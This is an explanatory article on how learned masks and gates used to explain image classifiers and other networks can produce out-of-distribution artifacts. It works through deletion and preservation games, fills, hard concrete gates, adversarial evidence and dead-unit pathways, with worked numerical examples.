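# Out-of-distribution artifacts in learned masks and gates that explain neural networks

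## What is optimised when a mask or gate is learned to explain a network?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score for each of its classes, such as "robin" or "truck". It computes each score through millions of multiplications and additions, and a person can't tell from any of them which part of the image mattered. In one family of explanation methods, researchers remove part of the image, or switch off some of the network's internal units, and record what happens to the output. In the methods covered here, an optimiser chooses what to remove. It adjusts either a mask, which is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each pixel stays, or a set of gates, which are multipliers on internal units. It stops when it finds a few parts that are enough to keep the score, or whose removal is enough to destroy it, and those parts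 serve as the explanation.

Out-of-distribution artifacts are a characteristic failure of learned masks and gates. The optimiser can satisfy its objective by producing an image, or a pattern of internal activity, that almost never occurred in the network's training. The mask then shows a by-product of the optimisation, and the evidence the network used on the original image may lie elsewhere. How easily this happens depends on what the optimiser minimises.

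### Masks over the input

Write $x$ for the image, $x_u$ for its value at pixel $u$, and $f_c(x)$ for the network's score for class $c$, often a probability. A network of this kind needs a full grid of pixels, so nothing can simply go missing, and something has to stand in for whatever the mask takes out. That replacement is the fill, $r$. The masked input is then

$$e = m\cdot x + (1-m)\cdot r,$$

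computed pixel by pixel. Where $m_u = 1$ the pixel stays as it was, where $m_u = 0$ the fill replaces it, and a value of 0.5 gives an even blend. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, worked with three fills: an average colour, random noise, and blur. (With blur, their mask sets how strongly each pixel is blurred, which differs slightly from mixing in a blurred copy.)

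Earlier methods displayed the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed a little. Fong and Vedaldi objected that for a linear classifier, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, this gradient is $w$ for every picture, so it carries no information about any particular one. Differentiating with respect to a mask that replaces hidden pixels with zero instead gives $w_i x_i$ at pixel $i$, which is large only where the weight and the pixel are both large.

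They then posed the search for a mask as one of two games. The deletion game looks for the smallest removal that destroys the score:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]}\ \lambda\sum_u (1-m_u) + f_c(e).$$

The second term is the score on the masked image, which the optimiser drives down. The first adds up how much the mask has removed, and $\lambda$ sets the price per pixel; with a price of zero, wiping out the whole picture would usually do. The preservation game reverses both signs of the bargain and looks for the smallest part that keeps the score up:

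$$\min_{m\in[0,1]}\ \lambda\sum_u m_u - f_c(e).$$

The two games can select quite different regions of the same picture. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows this with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region contains little more than part of one seal's whiskered face, yet the classifier's confidence in "seal" stays above 90%. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals. Dabkowski and Gal therefore put both demands into one loss, along with penalties on the mask's size and roughness. The loss doesn't have to use a class score. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) lists the entropy of the prediction as an alternative for the deletion side, so that the mask is optimised to make the classifier uncertain in general.

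For a linear classifier, the deletion loss splits into one term per pixel, and the coefficient of $m_u$ is $w_u(x_u - r_u) - \lambda$. The best mask deletes exactly those pixels for which $w_u(x_u - r_u) > \lambda$, where replacing the image value with the fill lowers the score by more than the penalty $\lambda$. This condition depends equally on the image and the fill, so a pixel can be deleted because its own value raises the class score or because the fill lowers it, and the finished mask looks the same in both cases.

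Deep networks allow no such formula, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Trying every mask is also infeasible, because even a coarse 28-by-28 mask has $2^{784}$, or roughly $10^{236}$, all-or-nothing settings. Mask entries are therefore allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the loss a slope. Gradient descent starts from some mask, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry, moves all entries a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, returns any that have left the permitted range, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 such steps on a 28-by-28 mask that they enlarged to the size of the image. The drawback is that most of the masked images along the way, and often the last one too, contain pixels that blend the photograph with the fill and match neither.

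### Gates on internal units

The same idea works inside the network. Most image networks pass the output of each unit through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, read the ReLU as a gate that the input controls from below: a unit's value passes on or it does not. Their feedback networks add a second gate $z$ after every ReLU, and the desired class controls this one from above. For an image $I$ and a class $k$ with score $s_k$, they solve

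$$\max_z\ s_k(I,z) - \lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

which asks for the highest class score from the fewest open gates. With gates of exactly 0 or 1 this is an integer programme, and Cao and colleagues note that it is NP-hard, so that no efficient exact method is known. They let the gates range from 0 to 1 instead. All gates start open. Each round consists of one pass forward through the network and one pass back, after which every gate moves by 0.1 times the gradient of the score less $\lambda$, and values outside the range are cut off; 10 to 50 rounds suffice. A list of open gates is not a picture, as Fong and Vedaldi pointed out when they compared this method with their own, and to obtain one Cao and colleagues display the gradient of the class score with respect to the image once the gates have settled.

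Their objective raises the class score as far as it will go. Pruning methods ask for something more modest, namely the fewest units that reproduce the output the network already gave. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, write this pruning objective as

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\, m\cdot a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0\le\kappa.$$

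Here $a$ denotes the activations of all units on input $x$, $\Phi(x)$ is the original output, $\Phi(x; m\cdot a)$ is the output with the gates applied, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The number of nonzero gates, $\|m\|_0$, may not exceed a budget $\kappa$. Distillation guided routing replaces the budget with a penalty on the sum of the gates and lets each gate take any non-negative value. A gate above 1 amplifies its unit, so the search can also strengthen the units it keeps. Khakzar and colleagues report that this approach removes about 87% of a standard network, VGG-16, while preserving the prediction.

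Whether a mask is optimised to raise a score or to reproduce it matters for artifacts. A gap measure such as $\mathcal{L}$ penalises an output for being above the original as well as below it. The preservation game and the feedback network have no penalty for overshooting, so they keep rewarding a mask for raising the score beyond that of the original image. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) gives an example in which about 15% of a picture of a porcupine scores higher than the whole picture. This could be because the rest of the picture contained evidence for other classes, but the score alone is not enough to rule out an artifact of the mask.

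### Hard concrete gates

Penalising the sum of the gates pulls all of them down, including those that should stay open, because a gate of 0.9 adds more to the penalty than one of 0.3. Penalising the number of non-zero gates avoids this, since a gate of 0.01 adds as much as a gate of 1, but the count is flat except for a jump at zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) avoids this problem by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open, which changes smoothly. The method was developed to make networks smaller during training.

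Their hard concrete gate takes four steps to sample. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Combine it with a learned number $\log\alpha$, which leans the gate towards open or closed, and a temperature $\beta$, which controls how sharply the values crowd towards the two ends:

$$s = \text{Sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big).$$

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the interval between 0 and 1. Next, stretch $s$ so that it runs from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$. Finally, clip the result, so that everything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and everything above 1 exactly 1. The expected number of open gates then has a simple form,

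$$\sum_j \text{Sigmoid}\big(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)\big),$$

and this sum is the size penalty. For a neutral gate ($\log\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$) each term comes to about 0.77. Such a gate is fully closed in some 23% of draws, fully open in another 23%, and in between for the remainder. When training ends the noise goes, and a gate with a low enough $\log\alpha$ stays at exactly zero.

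Louizos and colleagues learned the gates together with the network's weights. An explanation has to leave the weights unchanged, because it must explain the network as trained. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) used the gates with the weights fixed. Their method masks words, or the internal states that a language network computes for them, and replaces them with a learned vector. It requires exact zeros because any other value, however small, may leak information about the word. They also tested how well the relaxation finds the true optimum by comparing it with exhaustive search on sentences of up to 25 words. Hard concrete gates reached an optimal selection for 33% of the sentences, against 9% for REINFORCE, an older technique that keeps the gates binary and estimates the gradient from samples.

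An explanation can be misleading even when the optimisation is perfect. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s, which it did with over 99% accuracy. Exhaustive search returned a single 8 as the explanation, because that digit alone yields the same output. Yet the network must have counted both digits to be so accurate. The search found what could suffice for the output, but the researchers wanted to know what the network had used. They call this hindsight bias. It can occur without the network behaving strangely, and it would remain if every out-of-distribution artifact disappeared.

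### How the gradient reaches the mask

To improve a mask, the optimiser needs the slope of the score with respect to every entry. Backpropagation supplies it. After a forward pass has produced the score, the chain rule runs backwards from the output: each layer multiplies the incoming gradient by its weights, and each ReLU lets the gradient through only where its unit was active. What arrives at the bottom is $\partial f_c/\partial e_u$, the sensitivity of the score to each value of the masked image. One more application of the chain rule gives the slope for the mask, and the same reasoning gives the slope for a gate $z_j$ on a unit with activation $a_j$:

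$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m_u} = (x_u - r_u)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_u},\qquad \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial (z_j a_j)}.$$

For a colour image, the first expression is a sum over the three channels. This gradient is zero for a pixel that already equals the fill. It is also zero for the gate of a unit whose activation is zero, unless changes to other gates make the unit active.

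Apart from the last factor, this is the computation that finds adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and they found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The link to masks becomes plain once the masked input is written as the original plus a change:

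$$e = x + (1-m)\cdot(r - x).$$

Learning a deletion mask means finding a perturbation of the image that lowers the score of the correct class, as an adversarial attack does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes attacks that clip every pixel back into its valid range after each step, much as Cao and colleagues clip their gates. Fong and Vedaldi call the search for adversarial examples complementary to their own search.

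The mask has less freedom than the attacker, because it can move a pixel only towards the fill, and by the same fraction in every colour channel. With tens of thousands of pixels, that may still be enough to produce adversarial effects. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) quotes the usual explanation, which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. If every input value shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the effects add up, so the total effect on the output grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays the same size. The size penalty in the deletion game does little to stop this. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, fading every pixel by 2% incurs the same penalty as deleting about 1,000 pixels, but the faded image looks unchanged to a viewer. Fong and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a search for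 perturbations with a large effect usually ends in "pathological" ones that trigger adversarial effects.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

A network trains on inputs from some source, such as a large collection of photographs. An input is out-of-distribution when that source would practically never produce it. Fong and Vedaldi describe the images behind artifacts this way, as "sampled with negligible probability" when the network operates normally. Some inputs are further out of distribution than others. A slightly blurred photograph is close to what a camera produces, one with a flat grey hole is further away, and one with a pixel-fine pattern tuned to the network's weights is further still.

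Out-of-distribution needs a separate definition for activations. Each input produces one pattern, the values of all units taken together, so inputs from the training source produce a distribution of patterns. A gated pattern is out-of-distribution when practically no input from that source would produce it. This can happen even when the photograph is ordinary, since gates change only what happens after it enters the network. It can also happen when each unit's value is ordinary on its own. For example, if two units always fire together on real images, closing the gate on one of them creates a combination that the later layers have never received.

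Neither definition mentions explanations. Nearly every masked image is out-of-distribution to some degree, and a mask that relies on such an image may still highlight the right evidence. What the mask highlights is an artifact only if it comes from the mask itself, the fill or the optimiser.

### One optimised mask against many random ones

Random masking produces unnatural images as well, and in far greater numbers, which makes it a useful comparison. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score over random masks that happen to keep it:

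$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x\cdot M)\mid M_u = 1\big].$$

In practice, RISE runs the network on many masked copies of the image, weights each mask by the score its copy received, and averages the weighted masks. It needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, notes that RISE typically uses thousands of masks, each with its own forward pass, and that the averaging reduces noise.

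Averaging limits the effect of any one odd response. Suppose 4,000 masks each keep half of the image on average, and one of them happens to form a pattern that raises the score from 0 to 1. That changes a pixel's importance by at most 1/2,000. Averaging does not remove a bias that the fill introduces into every masked copy. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that masking pixels independently may cause adversarial effects, so they draw their masks on a coarse grid and enlarge them smoothly.

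If one mask in a billion triggers an abnormal response, a random sample of 4,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a gradient search can find it if a slope leads there, because the loss rewards extreme scores whatever their cause. The search returns a single mask chosen for its extreme score, so there are no other masks to average out an artifact. Fong and Vedaldi saw this with their own deletion loss, and reported that such objectives are "strongly attracted" by artifacts and produce finely structured masks that trigger them.

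## How can a mask create or destroy evidence by itself?

In the preservation game, a learned mask can raise a class score by adding a pattern that activates the network, so the kept region seems to contain evidence that was not in the original photograph. In the deletion game, the mask can lower the score by introducing unusual values while the object remains visible. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) call the faulty evidence from such artifacts "adversarial evidence" in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

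Deletion by injection is easy to overlook because it lowers a class's probability just as removing real evidence does. Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of one class falls whenever the score of another rises. Suppose "cat" leads its only serious rival by 5 points, which gives it a probability of 0.993. A mask that adds 10 points to the rival's score lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.007 without changing the score for "cat". The mask then marks where it added evidence for the rival, and a reader will mistake this for the location of the evidence for the cat.

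### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a linear model scores an image of 10,000 pixels, each with the value 1. Half the pixels have a weight of +0.01 and half have a weight of −0.01, alternating across the image. The positive weights add 50 to the score and the negative weights subtract 50, so the score is 0, which the sigmoid function converts to a two-class probability of 0.50. Masked pixels are replaced with 0.

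Now let the mask dim only the negative pixels, by 5% each. This takes away

$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 2.5$$

points of opposition. The score rises to 2.5 and the probability to about 0.92. Every pixel is now either 1 or 0.95, a difference that few people would notice in a photograph. The size penalty registers 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 removed pixels, which is 2.5% of the penalty for removing everything.

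If the mask instead dims only the other half of the picture, the positive pixels, by 5%, the score drops to −2.5 and the probability to about 0.08, at the same penalty. The deletion game then succeeds even though the whole picture is still visible.

Neither result is likely to occur by chance. If a coin toss decides whether to dim each pixel by 5%, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.025, a hundredth of the change the optimised mask produces. Cutting out a square doesn't work either, because it removes as many positive pixels as negative ones. The optimised mask succeeds because it uses the gradient to follow the sign of each weight.

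Completely deleting 250 pixels of one sign would change the score just as much at the same penalty, but gradient descent instead fades many pixels slightly. When it starts from the intact picture, all pixels with the same weight have the same gradient, so they change together. With the probability as the score and a penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per pixel, the deletion game ends with every positive pixel faded by about 9%, a probability of 0.01, and a mask in which no region stands out.

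The preserved image's probability of 0.92 suggests support that the full image did not give. Each dimmed pixel, taken alone, did count for or against the class, but the network used all the pixels, their effects cancelled, and its output was 0.50. Considering pixels separately is even less justified in a deep network, where the effect of a pixel depends on its neighbours. For example, a unit that responds to the difference between two adjacent pixels is inactive on a flat surface, where the difference is zero. If the mask dims one of the two pixels, the unit becomes active and sends the layers above it a signal that has no counterpart in the photograph.

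### Swirls, marks in the sky and an altered cat

Fong and Vedaldi published two masks of this kind for GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier. Each came from running the deletion game against the top five classes together, on a picture that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. For a picture of a cup, they used their constant, noise and blur fills jointly. The mask drew highly structured swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the picture. For the other picture, they used only a constant colour. The mask should have deleted the pole in that picture, but the optimiser put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead.

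The objective itself rewards injecting evidence here. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the top five classes lose goes to the remaining classes. The mask can cause this shift by covering the pole or by drawing something that favours other classes, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

Dabkowski and Gal showed that a mask can destroy evidence almost invisibly. They multiplied an image by the mask, which amounts to a fill of constant zero. The classifier had recognised the original with high confidence as a "tabby cat", but it no longer recognised the cat in the masked picture, although a person can hardly see any difference between the two. This comes close to the reverse case in the worked example. Someone looking at the masked cup can at least see from the swirls that something is wrong, but would have no such warning with the cat. The mask itself may also look empty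 in print. Wagner and colleagues had to amplify one of theirs by a factor of 7 to make the small adversarial structures visible.

These three masks all destroyed a prediction, but a mask can also create evidence for one. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) optimised a mask to preserve the class "barn" on a photograph of a barn. Each pixel had its own freely optimised mask value, with no smoothness constraint. The masked image contains a barn outline that is not in the photograph. The class is correct, but the network's confidence in the masked image comes at least partly from lines that the mask introduced.

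Kolek and colleagues identify such artifacts with artificial edges and count them with a hallucination score:

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\text{edges in the explanation that the image lacks}\big)}{\#\big(\text{edges in the image}\big)}.$$

A score of 0.2 means the new edges amount to a fifth of all the edges in the original. On 500 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, unconstrained pixel masks for the network ResNet18 had extremely high scores, while masks under strong smoothness constraints scored close to zero. The barn is therefore not an isolated case, at least for masks with one free value per pixel. However, the score depends on what the edge detector picks up. The detector works well for bold drawings such as the barn, but a uniform pattern of 5% dimming could fall below its threshold and still change the prediction.

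The same experiment shows that a mask can score well on the usual goals of an explanation and still create false evidence. Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that each explanation retained by the share of the image's information that it retained. A high ratio should indicate a good explanation, because the explanation preserves the prediction with little of the image's information. But a mask that creates its own evidence can also raise the ratio, because it can preserve the prediction while keeping less of the photograph. When they measured information by entropy, the unconstrained pixel masks had the highest ratio of all the methods, and Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because of their hallucinated edges.

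### Why constant colours and noise are worse than blur

Fong and Vedaldi found constant and noise fills more prone to artifacts than blur, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. The fill matters because the mask changes pixel $u$ by $(1-m_u)(r_u - x_u)$, where $m_u$ is the mask value, $r_u$ the fill and $x_u$ the original image, so the mask can create a pattern only where the fill differs from the image.

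A mask that fades pixels towards a constant colour can create fine patterns on any surface that differs from that colour, even an empty one. The marks in the sky are an example. Suppose every pixel in a patch of sky has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the average colour has a brightness of 115. If the mask fades every second pixel by 10% towards the average, those pixels drop to 191.5, creating a regular pattern with a contrast of 8.5 levels. With blur as the fill, each pixel fades towards the average of its surroundings, which are also sky, with a brightness of perhaps 199. The same mask then creates a contrast of only 0.1 levels. Blur creates contrast mainly where the image already has detail, such as along edges. The swirls did follow an edge, the rim of the cup, but all three fills were used there, so the picture does not show which of them created the contrast.

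When the fill is noise, its difference from the image varies from pixel to pixel, often in sign as well as size. The optimiser can therefore select the pixels where the random value happens to push the score in the desired direction. This works only if the noise stays the same from one step to the next, because the optimiser can't fit a pattern to values that keep changing. Dabkowski and Gal recommend a random colour with high-frequency noise because an unpredictable fill makes a reliable artifact slightly harder to produce. Their recommendation is consistent with the risk described here if the noise is redrawn at each step.

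Dabkowski and Gal note that blurring does not remove existing evidence very well, especially in images with few fine details, such as seashores and mountains. A blurred coast, for example, still looks like a coast. If blurring the evidence barely lowers the score, the mask in the deletion game has to blur a larger area or lower the score in some other way.

A fill can also introduce evidence before any optimisation. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which may suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Even grey, the average colour, can lead a network to favour some classes over others. Wagner and colleagues measured the entropy of four networks' predictions for a plain grey image and found large differences. The maximum entropy is 6.91, when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. AlexNet's prediction was close to that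 at 6.90, while GoogLeNet's was only 4.08, about the same as an even split among 59 classes.

Strongly blurred photographs had an average entropy of 3.22 in ResNet50, compared with 5.09 for the grey image. The blur may have preserved some of the photographs' class information or added its own, and we can't tell which from the entropy. So for ResNet50, blur is a less neutral fill than grey, even though it gives a mask little material for creating new patterns.

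### How a mask differs from adversarial noise

An adversarial attack can shift every pixel up or down, but it keeps each shift below a limit $\epsilon$ so that nobody notices. A mask can shift pixels only towards the fill, usually by the same fraction in all colour channels, although Wagner and colleagues learn a separate mask for each channel. But a mask has no limit per pixel, so it can replace any pixel with the fill, or even the whole image if the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

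In the worked example, an attacker with a limit of 0.05 can lower all the negative pixels and raise all the positive ones to 1.05, if the format allows such values. This gains 5 points, twice as much as the mask gained by dimming half of the pixels by the same amount. The mask can't brighten anything because its fill is 0, but it can dim pixels by more than 5%. If it removes the negative pixels entirely, it gains 50 points, ten times the attacker's maximum, and produces an image that no small perturbation can reach.

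A mask can also undo an attack. Fong and Vedaldi added adversarial noise to photographs, limited to 8 brightness levels, and then ran the deletion game against the false label. The masks looked abnormal, and a second classifier given only the masks could tell attacked photographs from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. When the masks were applied to 5,000 attacked images, the network returned to its original label in about 41% of cases. An adversarial pattern in a mask is an artifact only if the search for the mask put it there. Here the noise was already part of the input and had caused the false label, so the masks' odd appearance reflects something real.

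### Starting from an empty image

An optimiser can start with every mask value at or near zero, so that the network sees only the fill instead of the full photograph, and bring pixels back step by step. Wagner and colleagues call this the generation game if the aim is to build up the class score. In their repression game, the optimiser brings back whatever does not support the class. They warn that both games are especially prone to adversarial evidence.

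The slope for a mask value, $(x_u - r_u)\,\partial f_c/\partial e_u$, explains much of this, because its second factor depends on the image that the network currently receives. At the start of the preservation game, that image is the photograph. The class score is usually high already, so the optimiser gains most by removing pixels that the score does not need. At the start of the generation game, the network receives a blank image, and the second factor measures how changing each pixel of that blank image would change the score for class $c$. The photograph affects the slope only through the first factor, which fixes the direction in which each pixel may move. The first step is therefore an adversarial step on a blank image, restricted to those directions.

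Starting from the fill also makes it easier for a mask to promote the wrong class, because there is less of a lead to overcome. If 1,000 classes are tied, any one of them needs a lead of only 6.9 points to reach a probability of one half. On a photograph in which another class leads by 15 points, the mask would first have to make up that difference. Wagner and colleagues found that an unprotected mask could create evidence for any class they tried on a plain black picture.

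False evidence can also contaminate an explanation of the correct class. Wagner and colleagues ran the generation game on a photograph of an agama lizard that the network VGG16 had classified correctly. The mask produced a recognisable lizard when they used a safeguard against adversarial evidence, but kept far less of the animal when they didn't. They assume that the unprotected optimiser added structures of its own, so it needed fewer pixels to reach the goal. They showed only one picture and didn't test this assumption separately, but it fits the high ratios that Kolek and colleagues found for unconstrained masks. A smaller mask therefore isn't necessarily a better explanation than a larger one that preserves the prediction equally well.

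Destroying a prediction generally takes less change than building one. Wagner and colleagues compared all four games on GoogLeNet and found sparser explanations in the deletion and repression games than in the preservation and generation games. They say this is likely because a small change can be enough to shift the output from one dog breed to another, whereas evoking a class requires enough evidence for it. A deletion mask may therefore show only what separates two similar breeds, even when no artifact is involved.

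### Newer vision models

The demonstrations so far come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Many newer vision models are transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information from all of them. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-50 and a DINO vision transformer, which learned from images without labels. They optimise a region so that it preserves the network's embedding, the list of numbers with which the network summarises a picture, while the rest of the picture does not. They write that masks with a free value for every pixel can reach adversarial solutions under this loss, because the optimiser can exploit the extra freedom without producing a meaningful explanation.

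That extends the concern to losses that don't involve a class. Karimzadeh and colleagues make this argument but do not count such failures. The pixel masks in their comparison include smoothing, so the results can't show how often unsmoothed masks would fail on a transformer.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) applies mask optimisation to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. It uses a fully blurred image as the fill and the probability of the model's original answer as the score. The basic conditions for an artifact are present here too, because the optimiser follows a gradient through a large network and favours any change that moves the score in the desired direction. The strength of the effect has to be measured in such models, because it can't be determined from the figures for older image classifiers.

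### Networks that classify from a few scattered pixels

A network may really respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, so a mask that looks like nonsense isn't necessarily an artifact. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features. Its masks either leave a pixel unchanged or replace it entirely with the average value, so unlike the masks above, they can't fade a pixel by 5%.

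Carter and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The procedure starts with the full image and repeatedly removes the pixel whose absence lowers the network's confidence least. The order of removal ranks all the pixels. They kept the last 5% to remain, about 51 pixels, and gave the network these sparse images. They then trained new networks on such images alone. For comparison, they did the same with 5% of pixels chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy on test images for two of their networks.

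| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |

Four people who classified 100 images from only their selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time on average. On ImageNet, a network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels still reached 71.4% accuracy. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For "pizza" they lay along the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they lay in the sky.

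Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the data, which the networks have learned to use. Part of the evidence for this is strong, because even random pixels allow a new network to classify half of the images correctly, five times the rate of guessing. Sparse pixels that look meaningless therefore carry information about the class.

The figures for selected pixels need more caution because the selection used the original network's prediction, on the test images as well as the training images. A new network could therefore learn to infer that prediction from the positions of the kept pixels. It is unclear how much of the gap between 50% and over 92% comes from this. The worked example has the same problem on a small scale. If a search keeps 250 positive pixels at full value and sets the rest to zero, the probability is again 0.92, although the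 full picture gives 0.50. Similarly, Carter and colleagues found that their networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5% than on the full images.

Two further results show that the selection depends on more than the data. The pixels selected for one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy in that network but only 25.8% in a second ResNet18 with different random starting values. The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their procedure breaks ties between equally unimportant pixels. That cluster is an artifact of the search in the strict sense, even though every pixel in it kept its original value.

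If a network does overinterpret images by relying on scattered pixels, a faithful mask has to show those pixels. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour explanations that look right to people may lead users to believe that a model works as intended.

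## How can gates open routes that the input never used?

Closing one unit's gate changes the input to later units, so gates can create false evidence even when the image stays the same. If the closed unit had kept a later unit at zero through a negative weight, the later unit may become active and pass on a signal that the original image never produced.

A network of five units is enough to show this. Suppose that on some input $a = 2$ and $b_1 = b_2 = b_3 = 1$, and that these units feed a fifth unit $c$ and the output $y$:

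$$c = \text{ReLU}(a - b_1 - b_2 - b_3) = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0,\qquad y = b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + 1.5c = 3.$$

The three $b$ units produce the whole output. Unit $c$ is dead, meaning its activation is zero on this input, and $a$ contributes nothing because it reaches the output only through $c$. When the gates on all three $b$ units are closed, nothing offsets $a$, so $c$ rises to 2 and the output is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, as before. The size penalty is 2 for this false route and 3 for the true one, so a search for the fewest units that reproduce the output should return $a$ and $c$, even though neither contributed to the original output.

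### Why a dead unit should get no credit

Khakzar and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with the pruning objective. Their argument uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each unit with the average change it makes on joining a group of other units. For unit $j$ in a layer of $N$ units it is

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{C}\frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(\Phi(C\cup\{j\}) - \Phi(C)\big),$$

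where $C$ runs over all groups that leave out $j$, and every unit outside the group has the value zero. If $j$ is dead, its value is zero whether it belongs to the group or not. The next layer receives the same numbers in both cases, so every difference in the sum is zero, and so is the Shapley value.

The proof assumes that the layer's activations stay at their original values. Without that condition, the result fails in the five-unit network. If all five units are players in one game and the network recomputes $c$ for each group, $c$ and $a$ each get a credit of 0.3, and each $b$ unit gets 0.8. $c$ gets credit only from groups that contain $a$ and at most one $b$ unit, because only those combinations make $c$ active. A Shapley value can therefore contain the same artifact as a learned gate if calculating it lets dead units become active.

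Khakzar and colleagues connect the lemma to what activations mean. They argue that in a ReLU network, a positive activation encodes a feature that is present in the input, and a zero means that the feature is missing. They call a sub-network that connects input to output a "pathway", and they call a pathway undesirable if it contains units that were dead on the original input and became active only because the search removed other units.

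### A search built to find dead units

To show that the pruning objective permits such pathways, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm that looks for them on purpose. It gives each unit the score

$$s_j = \left|a_j\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a_j}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the output would change if the unit's activation went to zero. It removes the unit with the lowest score, recomputes all scores and repeats. An ordinary greedy search would remove dead units first, because their score is zero. This algorithm passes over every unit with a score of zero and removes the lowest-scoring unit among the rest.

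On the five-unit network, the algorithm finds the false route. At the start, $a$ and $c$ score 0 and each $b$ unit scores 1, so the algorithm removes one $b$ unit, and the output drops to 2. Removing a second $b$ unit activates $c$ with a value of 1, and the output rises to 2.5. Now $a$ scores 3, $c$ scores 1.5 and the last $b$ unit scores only 0.5, because it adds 1 to the output directly and takes away 1.5 through $c$. The algorithm removes that unit too, which leaves $a$ and $c$ and an output of 3. The ordinary search would have removed $a$ and $c$ first and kept the three $b$ units.

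Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the units it kept had been dead on the original image. Because the algorithm avoids removing dead units by design, this result shows how far the wrong units can satisfy the objective, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary search goes wrong. Methods that weren't designed to fail provide better evidence of that.

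### Distillation guided routing and its starting value

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, distillation guided routing, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. For a single image, they learn one gate for each output channel of each layer, where a channel is the grid of values that one filter produces. They train the gates by distillation, meaning that the gated network learns to reproduce the output of the full network, and they apply the penalty described earlier to the sum of the gates.

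Wang and colleagues join the gates from all layers into one code per image. They train a classifier on these codes to tell adversarial images from real ones, and report a high success rate. The codes must therefore carry information about the input, but they could do so even if some of the open gates belonged to units that were dead before the search began.

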